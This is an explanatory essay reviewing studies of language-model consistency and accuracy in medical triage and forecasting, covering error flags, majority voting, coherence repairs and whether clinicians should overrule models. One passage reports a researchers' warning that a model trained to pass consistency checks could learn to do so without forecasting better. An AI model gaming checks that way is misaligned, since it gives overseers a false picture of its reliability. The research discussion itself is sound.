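In medicine, the link between consistency and accuracy is sometimes very strong. The six models in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* had accuracies from 55% to 87% and gave the same answer in 73% to 96% of repeated runs, and the two measures correlated at 0.98. Some of this is automatic, because a model with few errors can't contradict itself often. But Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, found no such link among five small models that answered medical questions in five styles of wording.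 Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent on questions from the US medical licensing exam, but it got 40% right, compared with 49% for the less consistent Llama 3.2.

Researchers also disagree about whether models become more coherent as they become more capable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of a model's error that varies from run to run. Compared with smaller Qwen3 models, larger ones had a lower share on easy questions and tended to have a higher share on the hardest ones. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data for three model families and found that the largest model in each gave inconsistent answers less often than the smallest.

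Both results can be right, because they measure different things. A model that gives the right answer in eight runs out of nine gets the maximum score of 1 on Hägele and colleagues' measure, since its only error is a lapse, while a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight runs out of nine scores 0.125. The measure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model contradicts itself, but it is more useful for estimating what share of a model's mistakes come and go, which repeating the question might reveal.

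The evidence that coherence improves with accuracy is weaker for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on multi-step tasks such as changing an airline booking. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but reliability rose only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

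### How to score an error flag

An error flag is any test that marks some of a model's decisions as suspect. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, of which 80 are wrong, and a flag marks 100 decisions, of which 40 are wrong. The flag's sensitivity, the share of errors it marks, is 50%. Its precision, the share of marked decisions that are errors, is 40%, compared with 8% for decisions picked at random.

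A flag's precision falls as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to find. Suppose the model makes only 20 errors, and the flag still marks half of them and the same 6.5% of right decisions. It then marks 10 errors and 64 right decisions, so its precision falls to 14%.

Many flags are scores, such as the share of 20 runs that gave the most common answer, so someone has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off that flags more decisions catches more errors but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity (the share of wrong decisions flagged) against the share of right decisions flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong decision looks more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A useless flag has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

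In the example with 80 errors, the flag marks only the wrong decision in 46.7% of such pairs, and marks both or neither in 50%. Its AUC is therefore 0.467 + 0.25, or about 0.72. With 20 errors the AUC is the same, even though precision is much lower. A vendor that reports only the AUC hasn't told a hospital how many false alarms its doctors would have to read for each error they found.

### Asking the same question again

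The simplest way to use incoherence to flag decisions that may be wrong is to run the model several times and mark the cases where its answers differ. Han, Shin and colleagues tested this in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, published in June 2026. They gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society's online quizzes, 20 times each, and asked for a confidence from 0% to 100% with every answer. Two of the models did better than the people who had taken the quizzes, mostly radiologists and trainees, whose median accuracy was 59%.

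The researchers compared three flags. The first used the share of runs that gave the most common answer, the second used the confidence stated with the model's first answer, and the third used the product of that share and the average stated confidence.

| | First answer right | AUC, agreement between runs | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.790 | 0.532 | 0.826 |
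| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.740 | 0.719 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.668 | 0.706 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.629 |

Gemini was the only model for which repeating the question was clearly better than asking for a confidence, and its stated confidence was hardly better than chance. For the other models, the AUCs of the two flags differed by less than 0.04, and 94 cases are far too few to detect a difference that small. Agreement between runs was significantly better than chance for every model except GPT-4o. Combining the two flags gave the highest AUC for three of the four models, but Han and colleagues devised the combination after collecting the data, so it needs a test on new cases.

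These results give some support to reviewing unstable cases, because the flag worked best in the two models that beat the human median. But flagging cases this way is slow. GPT-5 took 71 seconds to answer a case once and about half an hour to answer it 20 times, although about ten runs were enough to make the measures stable. The test also used quiz questions with five options, so it doesn't show how well the flag would work on free-text reports.

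A flag that works for one model may not work for another. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested semantic entropy, which groups a model's repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. On 200 trivia questions, its AUC was 0.69 for a small Llama model and 0.89 for a small Qwen model. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the true difference may be smaller. *Calibrated?* (2026) cites two studies to support the claim that semantic entropy is the most consistently calibrated measure of uncertainty for clinical questions, but a hospital would still have to test it on its own model.

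Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer can also improve accuracy. In the ultrasound test, this raised Claude's score from 46 cases to 52, but Gemini's fell from 70 to 68. Han and colleagues suggest that Gemini tended to repeat its mistakes. If so, voting can't correct those mistakes, and flagging cases where the answers disagree can't find them.

### Errors that never change

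In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four models trivia and science questions and called an error stable if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, distinguished unstable errors from right answers with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. For stable errors, the AUC was only 0.36 to 0.54. An AUC below 0.5 means the errors tended to look less suspect than the right answers. This can happen because right answers sometimes vary, whereas stable errors by definition do not.

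Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, Tan and colleagues found that unstable errors became much rarer as models grew, while stable errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If that pattern holds in newer models, repeating the question will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes. The pattern may hold only for fairly easy factual questions, since Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error that varied tended to grow on hard ones.

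Hard questions can produce stable errors too. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), agreement between five answers was almost useless for flagging errors on 200 difficult medical questions, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on questions that people often get wrong, and explains that models pick up popular misconceptions and repeat them confidently.

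Rewording the question instead of repeating it doesn't solve the problem. In Hariprasad's test, Gemma 2 gave the same answer to all five wordings of 127 of the 200 licensing questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. Its overall accuracy implies that it also got 43 of the other 73 questions wrong. The error rate was 61% when the answers agreed and 59% when they didn't, so a doctor who reviewed the inconsistent cases would have found no more errors than one who reviewed the same number at random. Gemma 2 is small and was wrong most of the time, so there is no reason to expect the same figures from a leading model, but the test shows that a model's contradictions can be useless for finding its errors.

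Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, asked AI models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They reworded each question and counted an answer as changed if any rewording reversed it. The models were Google's MedGemma, a radiology model called LLaVA-Rad, and versions that researchers had retrained to answer rewordings consistently. The published results for PadChest, the larger of the study's two datasets, are detailed enough to calculate how well a changed answer would have flagged errors.

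| | Answers that changed | Error rate, changed | Error rate, unchanged | Share of errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 82% | 60% | 49% | 84% |
| MedGemma, a few layers retrained | 44% | 60% | 4% | 92% |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | 24% | 66% | 56% | 27% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 1.5% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| LLaVA-Rad, retrained | 25% | 20% | 44% | 14% |

The flag would have caught 225 of the 244 errors made by one version of MedGemma, but only one of the 127 made by the original LLaVA-Rad. For both versions of LLaVA-Rad, the changed answers were wrong less often than the unchanged ones, though only 11 of the original model's answers changed.

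LLaVA-Rad rarely contradicted itself because its answers mostly didn't depend on the X-rays. When Sadanandan and Behzadan removed the image, 98.5% of its answers were consistent across wordings and the same as before. It was right 83% of the time, but the correct answer to 81% of the questions was "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have done almost as well.

However, PadChest is a poor test of how often this would happen in practice. The published figures imply that the original MedGemma would have been right about 98% of the time without the X-rays, compared with 42% with them, so the wording of the questions seems to have given away most of the answers. The other dataset is smaller, with 98 questions, but has about equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. On that dataset, the fully retrained MedGemma changed only 4% of its answers, and 79% were consistent and stayed the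 same without the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan call such answers "dangerous" and recommend testing every model with the image removed. This is a good way to find out whether a model uses the X-rays at all, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. An answer can stay the same because the model didn't use the image or because the image supported the answer it would have given anyway. Sadanandan and Behzadan also report a negative correlation (−0.89) between changed answers and "dangerous" ones, but this follows partly from the definitions, since an answer that changes with the wording can't count as dangerous.

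### Consistent answers and stated reasons

A model may also answer consistently but give reasons that had little effect on its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* asked models to name five clinical facts behind each answer, then removed each fact from the question and asked again. A fact counted as a real reason if removing it changed the answer. Only 23% of the facts counted, and the share tended to be lower for models with more consistent answers (a correlation of −0.47).

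The test measures whether an explanation is faithful to how the model behaves, not whether the answer is right. Right answers had less faithful explanations than wrong ones, with 21% of the facts passing compared with 40%. This may be because easy cases often contain several clues to the diagnosis, so removing one makes no difference, rather than because the right answers were lucky.

The link with consistency may be partly an artefact as well. A model that often changes its answer for no reason will sometimes do so when a fact is removed, and the test will count that fact as a real reason for the answer. OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in only 73% of runs, so asking it again would often have produced a change. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to compare how often the answer changes when a fact is removed with how often it changes when nothing is removed. The study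 is good evidence that consistent answers don't guarantee faithful explanations, but only weak evidence that consistency makes explanations less faithful.

### What a passed check is worth

Incoherence is usually much stronger evidence of error than coherence is of correctness. If a model gives yes-or-no answers with 95% accuracy and contradicts itself on 4% of pairs of equivalent questions, a contradiction raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 5% to 50%, but a match lowers it only to 3.1%.

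Half of the answers in contradictory pairs are wrong, so the flag's sensitivity is d/(2e), where d is the share of pairs that contradict each other and e is the error rate. In this example the sensitivity is 40%, so the other 60% of the errors are in pairs that passed the check. To calculate this, a hospital needs both the disagreement rate and the error rate, and measuring the error rate requires reference answers.

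A failed check is weaker evidence of error when a case has no single right answer. Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions intended to rule out both explanations and asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models each question 20 times. The models took an average of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question. So some of the instability that other tests find in leading models may not be error. A hospital that flags every unstable case will send its doctors some cases in which either decision is reasonable.

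A second model can expose some of the errors that repeating the question to the first model misses. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors. But two models can also disagree because the second one is wrong or because the case is a close call. Flagging disagreements between models would have marked about half of the decisions on Landon and colleagues' four hospital cases.

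## Making the model more coherent before it is used

A hospital can try several ways to make a model more coherent before using it, from changing a setting to training a second model. Almost all of them can reduce contradictions, but some leave the number of errors unchanged, and a few increase it.

### Fixing the random seed

A language model's random choices depend on a starting number, the seed. If the operator uses the same seed every time, the same input should get the same output. Setting the temperature to zero is meant to have the same effect, but the output can still vary.

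Neither setting makes the decisions better. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of making the right yes-or-no decision about each of 100 patients. Two runs will disagree on about 32 of them. Fixing the seed eliminates the disagreement, but the model will still be wrong about roughly 20 patients, the same ones every time. The hospital also loses a way of finding these errors, because repeated runs no longer give different answers. A buyer should therefore test a model with several seeds even if the product will use only one.

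*Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* reports a test in which ChatGPT 4o sorted 3,831 referrals to eye clinics three times. It got 72.3% right in the first run and 68.1% in the second. Keeping the settings from the better run may not help, because a random seed that did better on old referrals by chance is no more likely than another to do better on new ones. The gap of 160 referrals would also be unlikely if chance had acted separately on each referral. Something else probably differed between the runs, and a fixed seed might not have controlled it.

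Repeatable decisions are easier to investigate after a complaint, and a claimant can't get a false claim approved just by sending it again, though rewording it might still work.

### A standard input form

A form with fixed questions and tick-box answers removes differences in wording from the model's input. An anxious patient and a calm one with the same symptoms would submit the same answers, so their tone couldn't affect the model's decision. But two nurses might fill in the form differently for the same patient, and the model could then still make two different decisions about that patient.

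A form could raise or lower accuracy. It can ask for facts that patients tend to leave out, as many did in the Oxford chatbot study, but like any checklist it can also miss important details.

Asking the model to standardise its own input is cheaper but may not work. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to rewrite each forecasting question in a standard way and then answer the rewritten version. The share of questions for which different wordings got probabilities more than 20 points apart rose from 12.5% to 14.4% for GPT-4 and from 30.8% to 37.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The models didn't always turn different wordings into the same standard question, and the extra instructions may have interfered with their forecasts.

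Even a perfect form leaves other contradictions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 350 families of related logic questions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both got 98.9% of the original questions right, but GPT-5.4 was consistent on only 86.6% of the families and GPT-5.4-mini on only 60.3%. Most models handled changes from active to passive voice well but had more trouble when a sentence's logical structure changed.

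### Changing the instructions

Changing a setting is often enough to let a model reason before it answers. In the same test, reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%, but GPT-5.4's consistency stayed at 86.6% and its accuracy fell. A fix that works on one model can therefore fail on a closely related one.

Fluri and colleagues also tried to make GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 more coherent about events and their opposites. They told each model to first write out the opposite of the question and then answer both together, so that it would reason about the same pair of questions whichever one it received. The table shows the share of tests with strong violations before and after the change.

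| | Event and its opposite | Different wordings | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% → 37.1% | 30.8% → 41.3% | 68.6% → 51.0% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% → 2.9% | 12.5% → 17.3% | 58.8% → 68.6% |

The instructions helped both models on the rule they targeted, but both did worse on different wordings. For GPT-4 the increase was only five questions out of 104, which could easily be chance. On Bayes' rule, one model improved and the other got worse. So the experiment gives no reason to expect that fixing one kind of incoherence will reduce another, though it doesn't prove that it makes another worse. It also couldn't show whether the forecasts became more accurate, because the events were still in the future.

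*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's answers about a statement and its negation, and asks further questions where necessary. It improved the results of both models tested on a set of logic problems with known answers, partly because they answered "unknown" less often when the answer could be worked out. In logic problems, the answer to a statement settles the answer to its negation, so one answer can be used to correct the other.

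### Voting over several runs

Another option is to run the model several times and use the most common answer. Suppose the runs are independent and the question is yes-or-no. Voting then improves accuracy only if each run is more likely to be right than wrong. If each run has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that at least three of five are right is 0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²), or 94%. If each run has a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 32%.

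Voting makes the model more consistent whether its individual runs are usually right or usually wrong. When each run is right 80% of the time, two separate five-run votes disagree 11% of the time, compared with 32% for two single runs. When each run is right 40% of the time, voting reduces disagreement from 48% to 43% but makes the model wrong more often. If those cases are the emergencies, voting makes the model more dangerous despite the gain in coherence.

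Taking a majority vote over a model's repeated answers can raise its overall accuracy while making it less likely to be right on most problems. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science problems. Voting reduced the chance of a right answer on 57% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many losses. These models were wrong most of the time, so voting should do less damage to a model that is usually right.

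Bahuguna also tried holding the larger vote only on problems where the model seemed unsure. If at least 75% of the first eight answers agreed, the method accepted that answer. Otherwise, it took a vote among 64 answers. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of using the larger vote on every problem. The method saved some computation, but it didn't prevent the harm that voting did on some problems, because the models often agreed on wrong answers.

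A hospital can estimate how much voting would improve accuracy before paying for extra runs. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two runs on cases with known answers are enough to set limits on the accuracy of a majority vote of three runs. If e is the error rate and d is the share of cases on which the two runs disagree, then for yes-or-no decisions with independent runs, rearranging Liu's limits puts the change in accuracy between (d/2)(d/e − 1) and (d/2)(1 − d/(1 − e)). The lower limit is positive whenever d is greater than e, so voting is certain to help if the two runs disagree more often than the model is wrong.

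For example, a model that is 95% accurate and disagrees with itself on 8% of cases would gain between 2.4 and 3.7 percentage points from a vote of three. If it disagreed on only 4%, it could lose up to 0.4 points or gain up to 1.9, because more of its errors would be stable and voting can't remove those. The measured disagreement and error rates are also uncertain, so a hospital with few test cases would need to allow for a wider range.

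Voting has had mixed results in practice. In Han and colleagues' ultrasound test, it significantly changed the accuracy of only one of four models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that voting made AI graders more accurate, but three to five votes gave most of the benefit.

Combining different models corrects stable errors only if the models make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority was often wrong too.

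### Adjusting linked probabilities

When a model gives probabilities, software can change them by the smallest amount that makes them obey the rules of probability. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen and the model gives them 60%, 40% and 20%, the total is 20 points too high. The software subtracts a third of the excess from each, which leaves about 53%, 33% and 13%. If that would make a probability negative, the software sets it to zero and subtracts the rest of the excess from the others.

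Ordering rules work in a similar way. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) describe a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second can't be more likely than the first, and the smallest adjustment that fixes this sets both to 45%.

If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the adjustment has improved both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the adjustment has made it worse. The sum of the squared gaps from the true chances still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, as guaranteed by the theorem that a better coherent forecast exists. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that each forecast improves, and the hospital may need only one of them.

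Paleka and colleagues tested adjustments of this kind with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question it is given, the system writes one or more related questions and asks a model for all the probabilities. It adjusts these to the values that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the original ones, then returns the adjusted probability for the question it was given.

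Forecasts adjusted by ArbitrageForecaster can still be incoherent. Suppose the model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a reworded version and 70% for a further rewording of that version. ArbitrageForecaster adjusts the first forecast against the second and returns about 55%. When asked the second question, it adjusts that forecast against the third and returns about 65%, so the first two wordings still get different answers. Repeating the whole process helps, but each extra round can double the number of forecasts needed for a pair of questions, so four rounds can take 16.

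Paleka and colleagues ran the system on GPT-4o-mini with up to four rounds. It became more coherent on the rules it targeted, especially the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Targeting that rule and the rewording rule together improved coherence on both. But the system did not reliably become more accurate, or more coherent on rules it hadn't targeted. The researchers warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks could learn to do so without forecasting any better.

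Accuracy might not improve. One possible reason is that adjusting the forecasts for a question and its reverse equally mixes a better forecast with a worse one. In Yuan and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and a worse score of 0.176 on the same questions reversed. A coherent forecaster would get the same score on both.

### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

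Yuan and colleagues use the reasons behind the forecasts to decide which to change. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related ones about the opposite event, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. Each group has about seven questions, including the original. GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately, with a short explanation. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the whole group and gives a new probability for each question.

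The researchers trained the smaller model on past questions, giving roughly equal weight to matching the known outcomes, obeying the rules and staying close to GPT-5.1's forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, after the release of both models, and averaged the results for questions from prediction markets and from datasets such as economic statistics. The Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138, and violations of the three kinds of rule fell by 83% to 90%.

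Negative numbers are improvements. These results are much better than ArbitrageForecaster's, but comparisons with other methods, including versions of the system with one part removed, suggest that the extra coherence did not cause the extra accuracy.

| | Brier score | Violations of adding-up rules | Violations of ordering rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Training without a penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
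| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest adjustment that obeys the rules | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method without GPT-5.1's explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Neither removing the penalty for incoherence nor replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the same question significantly changed accuracy. Removing the explanations eliminated most of the gain in accuracy but almost none of the gain in coherence. The gain in accuracy seems to have come mainly from training a model on real outcomes to weigh GPT-5.1's reasons. When GPT-5.1 reconciled the forecasts itself without such training, they satisfied every rule but became less accurate.

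Averaging ten forecasts gave about two-thirds of the full method's improvement in the Brier score, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. For a hospital that cares only about accuracy, averaging may be enough. The full method is more useful when someone has to act on several linked probabilities, because it removed far more contradictions. But it needs hundreds of past cases with known outcomes, which not every hospital will have for the decision it wants to automate.

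Yuan and colleagues measured coherence only on the three kinds of rule they had trained for, so the results don't show whether the method also improves conditional probabilities or reduces sensitivity to wording.

Other training experiments suggest that improvements sometimes spread:

- *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to forecast accurately, without rewarding coherence. Its violations fell by 15% overall on Paleka and colleagues' betting measure, but it became less coherent about events and their opposites.
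- *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) trained a small Llama model to use the logical structure of statements. With two of the three training methods tested, this roughly halved the rate of inconsistent answers to equivalent statements, including kinds of rewriting absent from the training.
- *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded models that look up documents for giving similar answers to different wordings. Accuracy rose or stayed about the same. Different wordings can bring up different documents, so the reward may favour facts that several documents support.

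Rewarding agreement can also fail to make a model more accurate. The X-ray models that mostly ignored the image would have earned a high reward because their answers were consistent. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), researchers trained two models on medical calculations and gave their reasoning to five other models. The five models' answers then agreed more often in both cases but became more accurate in only one.

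*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a way to measure incoherence that is more complete than checking a few chosen rules, and developers could use it in testing or training. A tester asks the model for the probabilities of a whole set of linked events, then calculates the largest profit per pound staked that a bettor could be certain of making by betting at those probabilities. De Finetti proved that this profit is zero if and only if the probabilities are coherent, so a model that scores zero breaks no rule of probability within that set of answers.

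This partly solves the problem of untargeted rules, because the score covers every rule of probability that links the chosen events. It doesn't cover events the tester left out, or guarantee that the model's later answers will be coherent. Andrews also describes similar tests for choices between goods and for decisions under uncertainty. He cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on an index of consistent spending choices. This was higher than human subjects scored in comparable experiments, though few people would consider it enough reason to let GPT-3.5 manage their money.

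Andrews ran no experiments, and he stresses that coherence is not enough. His proposal could make the tests better, but it gives no new reason to think that passing them makes a model more accurate. Yuan and colleagues' results, however, show that a repair can make a model both much more coherent and more accurate, as long as the repair also uses information about which answers are right.

### Testing the repaired model

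A hospital should repair the model first, then repeat the accuracy test and the consistency checks that the repair did not target. The earlier results no longer apply, because the repaired model is in effect a different model. The repeated tests should use new cases, because a repair chosen for doing well on the old ones will tend to look better on them than it really is.

The accuracy test should compare the model before and after the repair on the same cases, and include a separate sample of dangerous cases. The separate sample matters most for voting, which can raise average accuracy while making the model worse on the emergencies it usually misses. As in the comparison with people, a difference of one percentage point can easily be due to chance even with 1,000 cases, so a small loss may go unnoticed.

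The consistency checks a hospital should run depend on how it made the model more coherent. After fixing the random seed, it should test different wordings of the same case. After introducing a standard form, it should have two nurses fill it in for the same patients, and check that sicker patients still get at least as urgent a decision. After training the model to give consistent answers, it should remove the X-ray or the key symptom and see whether the answer changes when it should.

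The hospital should keep the repair if it reduces contradictions without lowering accuracy. If accuracy falls, the hospital should usually go back to the original model, however many contradictions the repair removed. But in tasks where people can gain by resubmitting or rewording a request, a small loss of accuracy on ordinary cases may be worth accepting for a model that is harder to exploit.

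## Letting people overrule a more accurate model

Even after repairs, a model will make some mistakes that a doctor or nurse could spot, and the simplest way to catch them is to let staff overrule it. But staff will also overrule some correct decisions. If the model is more accurate than they are, they have more opportunities to do harm than good.

### The broken leg

Psychologists were already arguing about this in 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' judgments with the output of simple formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The book also described the best-known case for overruling a formula. Suppose a sociologist's formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then says the professor has just broken a leg, it would be silly to stick with the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs because so few people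 in the data had one.

A triage model can miss a decisive fact in the same way. Its input may include only that a woman feels sick and tired, when her sister has just told the nurse that the woman took an overdose last night.

Meehl thought that such cases were much rarer than experts believed. In 1996 he and William Grove pointed out that the example is easy because the doctor can be practically certain that the leg is broken, and a broken leg practically rules out a trip to the cinema. A doctor's impression that a patient "doesn't look right" is usually less certain and less decisive, though it may still be useful.

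Some of Meehl's contemporaries objected to formulas more broadly. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Each person is unique, he thought, so an expert who understands the individual should be able to do better. Meehl answered that experts make predictions too, and anyone can count how many come true. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface to Meehl's book, in which he reported that no more than 5% of 136 studies had favoured the expert. In many of the others, experts and formulas did about equally well.

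Most of those studies compared the expert with the formula rather than letting the expert correct it. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Science* in 1989 that experts who could see a formula's output and depart from it generally did no better than the formula alone, because they made too many exceptions.

A language model, unlike Meehl's formula, can take a new fact into account if somebody types it in, so the nurse may not need to overrule the model about the overdose. She can add the overdose to the description and ask again. This is less reliable with an incoherent model, whose answer may change only because the wording did. Someone who dislikes the first answer could also keep rewording the case until the model gives the one she wants, effectively overriding it without leaving a record.

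### When an override improves a decision

Overrides improve on a model only if the person is more likely than the model to be right in the cases where she overrules it. Her accuracy on all cases is a poor guide to this. Suppose a model is right about 92% of patients and a doctor is right about 80%, the decisions are yes-or-no, and their errors are independent. For 1,000 patients, the expected results are:

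| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 736 | 184 |
| Model wrong | 64 | 16 |

The doctor and the model disagree about 248 patients, and the model is right about 184 of them (74%). If the doctor overruled the model every time they disagreed, she would correct 64 mistakes and make 184 new ones, which would reduce accuracy to her own 80%.

Real errors are rarely independent, since some cases are hard for everybody, but the conclusion doesn't depend on independence. However the errors overlap, the share of cases that only the model gets right exceeds the share that only the doctor gets right by 12 percentage points, which is the model's lead in accuracy. The model is right in 20 of every 28 disagreements, or 71%, if the two never misjudge the same patient, and in all of them if the doctor also misjudges every patient the model misjudges.

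A less accurate person therefore can't improve on a model by always following her own judgment, so she has to choose which disagreements to act on. Suppose the doctor knows a decisive fact about ten of the 1,000 patients, overrules the model on those ten, and is right nine times. Errors fall from 80 to 72. If she also overrules the model on 40 other patients because of hunches, and is right in about a quarter of those cases, she corrects ten more errors and makes 30 new ones. The total is now 92, so the hospital would have done better to forbid overrides, even though nine of her ten fact-based overrides were right.

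If staff overrule a model on more than twice as many yes-or-no decisions as it gets wrong, the overrides are certain to reduce accuracy. An override helps only when the model was wrong, and every other override turns a right decision into a wrong one. For a model with an error rate of 8%, the limit is 16% of decisions. A hospital can check this without finding out which overrides were right, as long as it has a good estimate of the model's error rate on the same kind of patients. Staying below the limit doesn't show that the overrides help, because staff who seldom overrule the model may still choose the wrong cases.

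### How people react to a model's mistakes

People often choose badly when they decide whether to trust an algorithm. The standard experiments are the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which used forecasting tasks such as predicting how well business students would do from their applications. Different groups of participants first saw forecasts made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's.

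Participants who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was the better forecaster. This was true even of those who had watched it beat the person. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. The participants were right that the algorithm was imperfect, but they didn't give enough weight to how the person was worse.

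Letting people make limited changes to a model's forecasts can make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; final version 2018), participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test, using either their own forecasts or an algorithm's. The researchers told them that the algorithm was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When participants had to accept its forecasts unchanged, about a third chose it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, or change ten of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked, about three-quarters chose it. In another of the paper's studies, a limit of two points worked about as well as a limit of ten.

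The participants who could make changes got better results because more of them used the algorithm. The experiment therefore supports allowing overrides to persuade people to use a model they could otherwise ignore. It gives much less reason to allow them in a hospital that can put the model in charge. A decision about whether to send a patient home also can't be adjusted by two points, though a hospital could limit how many decisions each person overrules.

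Other experiments have found the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked people to estimate a stranger's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise the estimate. Everyone received the same advice, but some believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Someone who guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and settled on 153 would have moved 50% of the way towards the advice. On average, people moved about 45% of the way when they thought it came from an algorithm and about 30% when they thought it came from other people.

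The two sets of results are compatible, since Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Their preference for the algorithm's advice also weakened when they chose between its estimate and their own, which is closer to what a doctor does. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied less on the algorithm than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. A hospital should therefore worry more about senior doctors overriding the model too often than the average result suggests.

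None of these experiments showed people an algorithm contradicting itself, and few others, if any, seem to have done so. It is reasonable to expect a strong reaction, because uncertainty about the future can excuse a wrong forecast but not a contradiction. But a contradiction doesn't show how much harm the mistake would do, so it might shock people less than a missed heart attack. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same model, show only one group its contradictions, and compare how often each group overrules it and how often each is right.

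It would be a mistake to trust a model less on every patient because it contradicts itself on a few. Suppose the model with 92% accuracy contradicts itself on 8% of patients when it reads two equivalent descriptions of each. It is right only half the time on those patients, so a doctor should trust her own judgment if she does better than that on them. But on the other patients the model is right about 96% of the time. If the doctor is 80% accurate on those patients and her errors are independent of the model's, the model is right in 85% of their disagreements. If she reacts to the contradictions by overruling the model more often on these other patients, she is making more of the overrides that are least likely to help.

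### Overrides at work

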